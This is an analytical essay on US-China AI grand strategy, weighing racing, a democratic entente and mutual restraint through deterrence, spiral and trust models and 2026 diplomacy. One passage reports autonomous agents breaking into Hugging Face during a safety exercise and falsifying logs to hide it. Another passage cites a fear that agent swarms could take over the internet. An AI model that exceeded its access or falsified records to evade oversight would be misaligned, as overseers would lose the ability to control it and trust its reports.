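# Racing, entente or restraint: how AI grand strategies fare when a rival's intentions are misjudged

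## Two ways to misjudge a rival

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and each government has to decide how to develop it without knowing what the other intends. If one holds back, the other might do the same or use the time to get ahead. Proposals for handling this are grand strategies, meaning long-range plans for how a state should use its economic, technological and diplomatic means to stay secure. Most proposals are versions of racing, entente, mutual restraint or a hedged strategy.

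A government that fears a rival's superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains, has a reason to hurry. But hurrying leaves less time for alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. A government therefore has a reason to slow down if it fears loss of control, a state in which humans can no longer correct or stop a powerful AI system. Most governments have grounds for both fears.

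### Four strategies and two kinds of rival

Racing means developing the most capable AI as fast as possible in order to get there first. Its advocates assume a large winner's advantage, which is how much better off the first state to obtain superintelligence is than the second. President Trump's version, which Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports from a press conference in November 2026, was "whoever wins SI wins". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI of every kind, so the official term covers far more than superintelligence as defined above.)

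An entente is a coalition of democracies that secures a lead in AI and denies rivals key inputs such as advanced chips. Its members also want to be ahead, but partly so they can offer rivals terms from a position of strength. A rival that accepts those terms gets a share of the technology's benefits.

Mutual restraint is an agreement by which both sides slow, cap or halt the most dangerous AI development. It might limit the computing power used to train a single system until researchers know more about alignment. A pause by one side alone doesn't count, so most proposals include a way for each side to check on the other.

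A government hedges when it chooses a strategy because it performs acceptably against any kind of rival. For example, the government might negotiate limits while building the data centres it would need if the talks failed. A hedged strategy will seldom look like the best choice in hindsight. The aim is to keep regret small, where regret is the gap between what the chosen strategy yields and what the best strategy would have yielded against the rival the government actually faced.

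How each strategy works out depends on the rival. A willing rival would restrain itself if it were confident that the other side did too. A defector would race whatever the other side did.

| Strategy | If the rival is willing | If the rival is a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | **Needless racing:** both sides run risks that both would have agreed to avoid | A race that no agreement could have prevented |
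| Entente | The rival may accept the terms; or it may take the denial of chips as an attack and race, which is needless racing again | The coalition stays ahead for as long as the denial works |
| Mutual restraint | Both sides slow down and gain time for alignment | **Misplaced trust:** the rival races, secretly or openly, and may pull ahead |
| Hedged strategy | Limits arrive later, or in a weaker form, than wholehearted restraint would have brought | A smaller lead than racing would have given, but some protection against the rival's cheating |

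Misplaced trust means holding back while the rival races, and needless racing means racing a rival that would have accepted and kept mutual restraint. Game theorists assign numerical payoffs to these outcomes, and the numbers matter a great deal, but the two errors can be identified without them.

The two types are a simplification. A government might be willing to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions but unwilling to cap the training of new systems. Its preferences may also shift with its position in the race. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in a VOA report on the US-China talks, observed that China is behind the United States but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said that Trump's confidence in the US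 lead gives him more leeway to approve discussions. If both are right, neither country has a fixed type for the other to discover.

Worse, behaviour doesn't separate the types very well, because a willing rival that expects to be cheated will race as hard as a defector.

### The deterrence model and the spiral model

The political scientist Robert Jervis described this problem in general terms in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), where he compared two accounts of how conflicts start.

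In the deterrence model, the danger is an aggressor that doubts its opponent's strength or resolve. The aggressor tests the opponent, often over something small. If the opponent gives way, the aggressor concludes that it can safely demand more, and does so. The remedy is to be firm early, even over issues not worth a fight in themselves.

In the spiral model, conflict can escalate even when both sides want only security. No authority stands above states to protect them, so each arms to protect itself and makes its neighbours less safe, a problem scholars call the security dilemma. Jervis was particularly interested in how psychology makes this worse. Leaders know that their own intentions are peaceful, and they tend to assume that the rival knows it too. When the rival arms in response, they therefore infer that it is hostile rather than afraid, and they arm further. The rival's leaders reason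 the same way, so firmness provokes the conduct it is meant to prevent. The remedy is reassurance, which may mean concessions, visible restraint, or simply attention to how one's own moves look to the rival.

The deterrence and spiral models each recommend the policy that the other warns against. Concessions encourage an aggressor to demand more, while threats confirm a frightened state's fears. Deterrence theorists usually cite Munich in 1938, and spiral theorists cite July 1914. Jervis thought that neither model held in general, and that much of the dispute was about what a particular adversary wants rather than how states respond to pressure. During the Cold War, deterrence theorists mostly saw the Soviet Union as expansionist and spiral theorists saw it as insecure, and each group's advice followed from its diagnosis. In the table's terms, misplaced trust occurs when a government reassures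 a defector, and needless racing occurs when it is firm with a willing rival.

A single fact seldom settles which diagnosis is correct. On 20 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese buyers were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they may buy under licence, as China tries to build its own (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Someone who starts from the deterrence model can read the low orders as a rival freeing itself from American suppliers in order to race without hindrance, while someone who starts from the spiral model can read them as the result of American export controls pushing China towards self-sufficiency.

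*Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (Andrew Kydd, 2005) defines trust as a belief that the other side prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting one's own cooperation, and mistrust as a belief that it would rather exploit. Trust in this sense has little to do with goodwill, and it comes in degrees. A government might think it 30% or 70% likely that its rival is willing to cooperate. It should cooperate only when that probability passes a threshold, which depends on how bad it would be to cooperate with a rival that exploits it and how bad it would be to refuse a rival that would have cooperated. Two states that are both willing to cooperate can therefore end up racing if each puts too low a probability on the other's willingness.

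Kydd's work supports spiral theorists less than this might suggest. He argued that trustworthy states can come into conflict, but that an observer who sees a conflict should become more convinced that the states involved are untrustworthy. He also concluded that most Western mistrust early in the Cold War was justified. How far his argument about observing conflict applies to AI depends on how often a willing rival would race anyway. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be willing or a defector. If a willing rival with no agreement in place races nine times in ten and a defector always races, then seeing it race should lower the government's estimate that the rival is willing only from 50% to about 47%.

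An act that a defector would be reluctant to take would move the estimate. Kydd thought that even deeply mistrustful states could reassure each other with such signals if they were in fact trustworthy. If a willing rival would open its data centres to foreign inspectors six times in ten and a defector only once in ten, seeing the rival do so should raise the estimate from the same 50% to about 86%.

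### Beijing's view of Washington

Chinese leaders face the same table, with the United States as the rival, and their evidence is just as mixed. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI with Xi Jinping on 20 November. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he has also declared that the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. Three days before he met Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented overseas centres had been on course to provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another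 7%.

China's Commerce Ministry said that the new rules violated understandings between the two leaders and warned of countermeasures, but the following week it extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers need for chips and military equipment. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, explained this patience by saying that US agencies have "different practices" and that Washington was still deciding what it wanted. That is close to Kydd's question, except that the rival may be a divided government. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours selling chips to China, while Bessent is more hawkish.

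Before the September summit, other Chinese commentators and state media were already arguing that the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, 2026). They expected Washington to tighten its controls whatever the outcome of the talks, and thought that more curbs would only speed up Chinese self-sufficiency. These commentators have an interest in telling Washington that its controls backfire, and their views may not be Xi's. But anyone who shares them will see an American offer of restraint as a way to gain time, just as American sceptics see Chinese offers.

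### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation at a summit in May 2026, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The first official AI talks of Trump's present administration followed in September. A Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) that they were held within the two countries' trade negotiations.

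Later that month Xi made a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, lists two results: a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House described the same results. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

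The channel addresses one realistic misjudgment, mistaking an accident for an attack. VOA cites a case in which nearly 700 autonomous agents, built with OpenAI's models, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if one country's agents got into the other's sensitive infrastructure in this way, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it had not ordered the intrusion.

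The September announcements left open much of what a working channel needs. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account with ties to China's state broadcaster, has a similar list: which events to report, how fast, with what information, and what happens if a side fails to report. It adds that the two governments first need a common definition of "major risk".

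Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" the next day, but KJZZ reported that no details of their content, timing or application had followed. The most specific result came from Bessent, who said the same day that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. VOA notes that this understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, and according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no limits on military systems. The understanding extends a pledge from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi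 agreed that humans must make the decision to use nuclear weapons. On 28 November, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had yet explained how the new understanding would work.

The two governments set the November round of the dialogue proper, a separate meeting of officials, for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The Chinese commentary's agenda was the common risk definitions, the reporting rules and a wider role for other countries. Neither agenda included a limit on how fast either country develops AI or how capable its systems may become.

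The September agreement and the Shenzhen announcements contain no such limit either. They provide for talks, warnings about accidents, and a human decision before major military action, which restricts how armies use AI but not how it is developed. Bessent deliberately kept the two matters apart, telling CNBC that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", in which American labs needed to keep their lead. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Chan called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

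## The case for racing

American officials keep limits on AI development out of their talks with Beijing largely because they think the United States has to stay ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the fullest argument for that view in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. His case rests on how much power superintelligence would bring and how hard it would be to recover from coming second, and he doesn't claim to know that China is hostile.

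### What the winner would gain

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, each more able than the best humans, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological gap does in battle. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition had no real advantage in troops or tanks. But the coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

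Nuclear weapons might not protect the country that loses the race. Better sensors could find its submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its missiles, and automated factories could build thousands of interceptors. If AI systems start improving themselves quickly, Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months might be enough to gain this advantage.

The rest of the argument depends on this claim, which is speculative. The political scientist James Fearon thinks nuclear states could find countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Mateusz, who writes for the research group Convergence Analysis, objects that being much stronger than an opponent is often not enough to impose one's will. The United States was far stronger than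 its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but failed to get the governments it wanted. He also thinks a race might give neither country a decisive advantage. If both kept making roughly equal progress, they could end up in a standoff like the Cold War, with more dangerous weapons.

Both writers use Iraq as an example, which suggests that they have different kinds of power in mind. American forces could destroy the Iraqi army much more easily than they could remake the Iraqi state. A lead in AI might likewise let a country disarm a rival but not govern the rival's people. That would fall short of world domination, but losing the race would still be a disaster.

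Aschenbrenner also had to persuade readers that China could win, since many in 2024 thought American export controls had ruled that out. He argued that China could make adequate AI chips with older manufacturing methods, at perhaps two to three times the cost for the same performance. China had also added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and he thought American labs were so badly protected that Chinese spies could steal their key algorithms. China has since found it harder to catch up on chips than he thought it might. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, judged in its 2026 annual report that the gap in computing power was still significant, mainly because of the export controls (UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026)). Aschenbrenner had supported those controls,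 so this finding supports his policy but weakens his warning that China could win.

Aschenbrenner thinks a Chinese victory would be worse than an ordinary defeat because it might be permanent. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or stage a coup. Robot soldiers and police could obey one leader perfectly, and AI systems could check every citizen for signs of disloyalty. He says he favours democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and democracies can correct their mistakes.

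Rendall and colleagues accept that it is reasonable to fear permanent dictatorship, but add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator at home. Aschenbrenner concedes that whoever holds such power will be tempted to crush opposition, and he hopes the American constitutional tradition will prevail. An American win would therefore still carry some risk of lock-in, and advocates of racing have to argue that this risk is much lower than it would be if China won.

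### Why racers want a lead before an agreement

Aschenbrenner fears dictatorship and loss of control, but he calls the idea of a treaty "fanciful". He argues that governments that take superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also see that falling a few months behind could leave them behind for good. Each would be tempted by breakout, which means gaining a decisive lead by cheating while appearing to comply with an agreement, and each would know that the other was tempted too.

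Aschenbrenner compares two kinds of arms control. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to large cuts but kept thousands of warheads each, so a secret programme to build more would have changed little. If they had both gone down to zero, the first to cheat could have dominated the other. He thinks an agreement to hold back on AI would be like going down to zero, because even a small secret programme could produce an overwhelming advantage.

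Aschenbrenner instead wants the United States and its democratic allies to build a "healthy lead" of perhaps two years. This is close to an entente, but his argument about safety would apply equally to a country racing alone. If the United States were only two months ahead, in his view, it would be too afraid of China to slow down while its AI systems rapidly became smarter than their makers. With a two-year lead, it could stop for six months at a critical point, or move much of its computing power to alignment research, and still be in front. He calls this being able to "cash in" part of the lead. Others cite the danger of losing control of AI as a reason for restraint, but he treats it as a reason to get further ahead.

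Some military writers make a similar argument. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, calls for the "Free World" to win the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the full range of human abilities, and to avert the existential risks that any winner would still face.

The obvious weakness is that a lead improves safety only if its holder chooses to use it for that. Rendall and colleagues doubt that Washington would, since the Trump administration has said it wants "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern about alignment. The holder also has to know how large its lead is, and AI capabilities are much harder to count than missiles. Aschenbrenner himself warns that spies could wipe out the American lead by stealing a finished system. A government that can't tell whether it is two years or two months ahead has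 a strong reason to act as if it were two months. Still, a country with a lead can slow down without falling behind, which neither side can do in a tied race.

Once the United States was clearly going to win the race, Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. China would accept safety rules and controls on the spread of dangerous systems. He has in mind the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which states accepted limits on weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology.

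But China might attack before the deal was offered, because its leaders would have most reason to do so once they could see they were going to lose. Aschenbrenner presents the deal partly as a way to head off "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage, and says in a note that states will have a big incentive to disable a rival's computing clusters before its advantage becomes irreversible. Rendall and colleagues think his plan still depends on China not launching a preventive war. They aren't sure China would launch one, because both countries have nuclear weapons and leaders may not take superintelligence seriously until late, but they think the danger would be much greater if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this danger follows from the racers' own assumptions. If superintelligence gives a decisive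 advantage and states are rational enough to know it, a losing state has to act before its rival gets there.

Another problem with the offer is that a country with complete military dominance could break its promise of non-interference whenever it liked, so Beijing would have to trust Washington with far more than Washington would have to trust Beijing with under a treaty.

### Racing in Washington

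In November 2024, the first of the Commission's 32 recommendations to Congress was for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, with a role for the Pentagon (MeriTalk). The commissioners described the United States and China as "neck and neck" across critical technologies, with the leader varying by technology, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. Mateusz notes that the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commissioners cited no evidence that the Chinese government intended to develop AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

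The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* lists the plan's measures, which include removing regulatory barriers, speeding up infrastructure projects, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government, especially the military.

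White House officials have described a different race from Aschenbrenner's. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Selling American chips to China may help the US win a contest over market share, since Chinese firms that can buy from Nvidia have less reason to build their own, but the same sales help the rival in a race to superintelligence. A country can also recover from losing market share. Officials who reject the idea of imminent AGI can still make a case for racing, but they can't use Aschenbrenner's claim that second place is permanent.

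President Trump speaks as though the advantage from winning the AI race is permanent. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called on companies and governments to slow the growth of AI capabilities, warning that humans could lose control. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they shared his concerns. Trump replied the next day that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins" (WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026)). He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", and on 14 September wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". That day he told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in a live phone call at a conference, that the danger was "a hoax" (The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Mike Johnson, the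 Speaker of the House, rejected a moratorium, warning that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China".

Trump made one argument about safety, that winning would help to address the risks (Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026)). But September 2026 was an early test of whether a leader would give up part of a lead, and he declined. He believed that the United States was ahead, and the heads of its leading labs were asking for some of that lead to be used for safety.

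A racer can reply that Trump ruled out only a slowdown led by the government. Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, told the labs to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and accused them of pretending to need permission. He also suspected them of wanting rules that would hold back newer competitors. And Trump didn't think the danger was real. He told Huang, "The robots are not going to be taking over the world." A president who had seen convincing evidence of danger might behave differently. So whether the holder of a lead would use it to slow down depends on how seriously they take the risk, however large the lead is.

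Arguments for building a lead can also make it politically harder to use that lead for safety. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release, said it would "let China take the lead on AI". If every safety measure is seen as helping China, no lead will seem big enough to allow for one.

### Which mistake racers fear

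Advocates of racing argue that trusting a hostile rival is a worse mistake than racing against a peaceful one. In their view, needless racing wastes money and goodwill. A government might build data centres too early and miss a chance for better relations, but later governments could repair much of that damage, whereas misplaced trust could permanently hand superintelligence to a dictatorship.

This ranking can favor racing even when the rival is probably willing. Suppose, for illustration, that needless racing causes a loss of 1 unit and misplaced trust a loss of 20. If *p* is the probability that the rival is willing, racing has an expected loss of *p*, because it is a mistake only against a willing rival, and restraint has an expected loss of 20 × (1 − *p*). Restraint is better only when *p* is above 20/21, or about 95%. This threshold is the break-even trust. If misplaced trust is 100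 times as bad as needless racing, the threshold rises to 99%, and no government is likely to be that sure of another's intentions.

Some advocates of racing are confident that China is hostile, or at least that it is already racing. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the defence contractor Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". According to Transformer, Altman told US intelligence officials as early as 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

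Some evidence counts against these claims about China. The country's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and the government hasn't centralised computing power as a serious state-led AGI effort would require. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China doesn't seem bent on racing, at least in public, though their evidence overlaps with Transformer's because both draw on work by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. A secret programme could look the same from outside. But the burden of proof should be on those who say the race has already started, particularly when many of them profit from it. Aschenbrenner has a financial interest too, as he runs an AI-focused hedge fund that reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

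Aschenbrenner's argument, however, doesn't depend on China racing now. He expects Chinese leaders to join the race once they understand what AI can do. He writes that he doesn't know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions and grants that it might behave responsibly with superintelligence, but he cites its treatment of Uyghurs and Hong Kong as reasons not to gamble on that. Trump's case doesn't rest on Chinese hostility either. When he rejected a slowdown, he also said that Beijing had been "very fair with us" and that he and Xi would get along (Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*).

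Reassuring evidence about China does little to persuade someone who reasons this way. If their estimated probability that China is willing rose from 30% to 70%, it would still be well short of 95%, so a critic has to challenge the ranking itself.

One objection to racing is that it may create the rival that racers fear. Mateusz distinguishes the claim that China would race whatever the United States did from the claim that racing is America's best option even if it provokes China. Racers more often make the first claim, but it is a prediction about Chinese behaviour and needs evidence. If they drop it, they have to account for the harm of turning a rival willing to cooperate into a competitor. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that Aschenbrenner's framing of AI as a national security contest makes the dangerous world he describes more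 likely.

The other challenge is that needless racing may do far more harm than wasting money and goodwill. If hurrying makes loss of control more likely, this mistake could be permanent too. Raising its harm in the example from 1 to 10 lowers the break-even trust from 95% to 67%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the break-even is 50%, and China's intentions become the main question again. Aschenbrenner himself says that winning a very close race would probably bring the world to the brink of "total self-destruction". Even on his account, then, needless racing is the less harmful mistake only if the United States can stay well ahead.

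## The case for a democratic entente

A country can gain the lead that racers want by working faster or by holding its rival back. Dario Amodei combined the two in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in a strategy he called an "entente".

### The stick and the carrot

Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to secure its own AI supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, which he called the stick. As the carrot, it would offer a share in the benefits of powerful AI to a widening group of countries in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. Its worst adversaries would grow more isolated until they were better off accepting the same bargain. They would then "give up competing with democracies" and receive the benefits without having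 to fight a stronger opponent.

He compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. He hoped it might lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies keeping the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. *The Hopium Wars* (2024), an attack on the plan by the MIT researcher Max Tegmark, quotes the passage at length.

The offer resembles the one Aschenbrenner would make to China, but Amodei relies more on keeping chips from rivals. That is safer than gaining a lead by working faster, which uses up time researchers need for alignment, and it lets the leader slow down for longer. This is probably the best reason to prefer an entente to plain racing, though Amodei made little use of the argument in 2024, when he also wanted to scale quickly.

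Tarun Chhabra, head of national security policy at Amodei's company, Anthropic, and a former Biden official, says the race to build the best models depends on electricity, talent and chips. Washington has little control over China's electricity supply or its engineers, so Anthropic concentrates on chips. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. He also thinks the United States can't safely sell chips to Chinese companies for civilian use. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he argued that Chinese technology firms stopped resisting the security services around the time Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public view, and that anything they have is therefore available to the army.

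### From scaling quickly to pacing

In January 2026 Amodei still recommended an entente in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of powerful AI. According to The Decoder's summary, he added the condition that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. At Davos that month he compared selling AI chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to RealClearPolicy's *The AI Arms Race* (2026), a hostile opinion piece.

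By September he no longer wanted to scale quickly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the call for a slowdown that Trump rejected, he said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet. Slowing down had made little sense to him in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but he now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

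He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading AI company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. For China he listed four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause (The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*). One level was a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves, which he modelled on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union.

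Amodei still wanted to deny China advanced AI technology. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. He also wanted to prevent unauthorised distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs without permission) and urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible" (NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*).

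In his latest statement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he wants the United States to pursue coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and he praises the White House for setting up the incident channel. He also wants American law to include speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems build their successors without human help. But he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build it first. In September, a full pause had been at the top of his list of possible agreements.

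The New Indian Express objects that Amodei wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The United States could do both if export controls slow China more than pacing slows the American labs. Whether they would is an empirical question, and it matters most if China is a defector.

### If China races regardless

If a rival kept going at full speed, the United States could slow down only by the length of its lead before falling behind. ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis, *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, puts China about six to seven months behind, a lead well short of the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

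ChinaTalk's analyst, however, thinks Chinese labs wouldn't keep going at full speed. They move quickly partly because they follow close behind American labs, distilling their models, adopting their proven methods, and gaining from published research and theft. Without this help they would be about 13 to 14 months behind. If American labs held each new model back for six more months to test it, Chinese labs would lose roughly six months of fresh models to learn from, and the real gap might stay the same or even widen. Limits on computing power would shrink the lead but probably not erase it. Each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so a lab that gives up a large share of its chips loses less ground than one might expect.

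This forecast is about something no country has tried. It also makes the entente look better than the raw gap suggests, because the leader's slowdown would partly slow the follower too. But even 13 to 14 months is only at the lower end of what Amodei hopes to gain. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that a year or two would be enough. He thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. If he is right, the United States could not plausibly hold a long enough lead.

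It is also unclear whether a lead in AI models would bring military domination. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in the best models would be enough when manufacturing, energy, minerals and logistics matter too.

The controls seem to have hurt Chinese labs. In written answers published by the U.S. Congress (2025), Anthropic cited Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, as acknowledging that chip shortages still held China back. Anthropic said Chinese labs needed up to four times as much computing power as a result. Yet in early 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that wiped out much of the lead Americans thought they had. Amodei cited DeepSeek as a reason for tighter controls, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, but a sceptic could cite it as evidence that controls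 don't work. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has told reporters that sales restrictions haven't slowed China down (Jones (2025), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*). Both men have a commercial interest in the question, since Huang wants to sell chips to Chinese labs and Amodei competes with those labs.

Chips also get past export controls. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in June that recent reports of smuggling and loopholes suggested "vast quantities" of the most advanced American AI technology had leaked out. The November rules on overseas data centres are meant to close another gap.

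Washington has itself loosened the controls. In January 2026 it moved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Trump both loosened and tightened the controls within a single year. Beijing can also retaliate against the controls. Kyle Chan of Brookings told NDTV that Washington has to "tread carefully" because China can withhold rare earths, and that American data centres rely on Chinese components. An entente therefore needs several successive governments to keep up a policy that hurts their own exporters and invites retaliation.

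A defector might also strike before the coalition shut it out, as it might in a plain race. Whether it could disable the leader's AI by force without starting a full-scale war is "hotly contested", according to Institute for Law & AI commentators. Under an entente, the target could be Taiwan's chip factories, because the coalition's hold on chips depends on them and on equipment makers in the Netherlands and Japan. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that treating AI as a zero-sum contest makes a US-China conflict more likely, possibly over Taiwan. China could remove much of the coalition's advantage by cutting off the factories' output, even without capturing them in working order, although it would lose chips as well. Amodei's aim of securing the supply chain would address this, but it takes years to build factories elsewhere.

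### If China would have agreed

The other mistake is to deny chips to a rival that would have accepted restraint. The magazine Current Affairs criticised Amodei's January essay for leaving out the security dilemma. Its critic also objected to his reasons for fearing China, arguing that autocracy concerns how a state treats its own people, while the danger to other countries depends on whether it is aggressive. Amodei concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression by the Communist Party, which the critic takes as support for this distinction.

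The distinction is somewhat persuasive, but the winner's advantage weakens it, because a state with no record of conquest might behave differently once it could disarm everyone else at little risk. That worry applies to any state, including the members of an entente.

Beijing has responded to Amodei much as the spiral model would predict. In a September editorial, the state-run Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook" that was "packed with containment provisions" (The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026)). It also accused him of trying to exclude China from global AI governance (Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would pose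 "grave danger" to the United States and the world. The day after his essay appeared, Chen Yixin, a senior Chinese security official, published an essay warning that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten China's political security.

These protests don't show that China is willing, because a defector that wanted American chips would make them too. But they suggest that Beijing sees the controls, not the offer of benefits, as the main part of the plan. The controls may also speed up Chinese self-sufficiency, a claim that has American supporters too, including RealClearPolicy. Critics of strict controls add that the competing technologies may surpass the originals, according to CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. Even a willing China would have good reason to build a chip industry that the coalition couldn't cut off, and it could use that industry just as well in a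 race.

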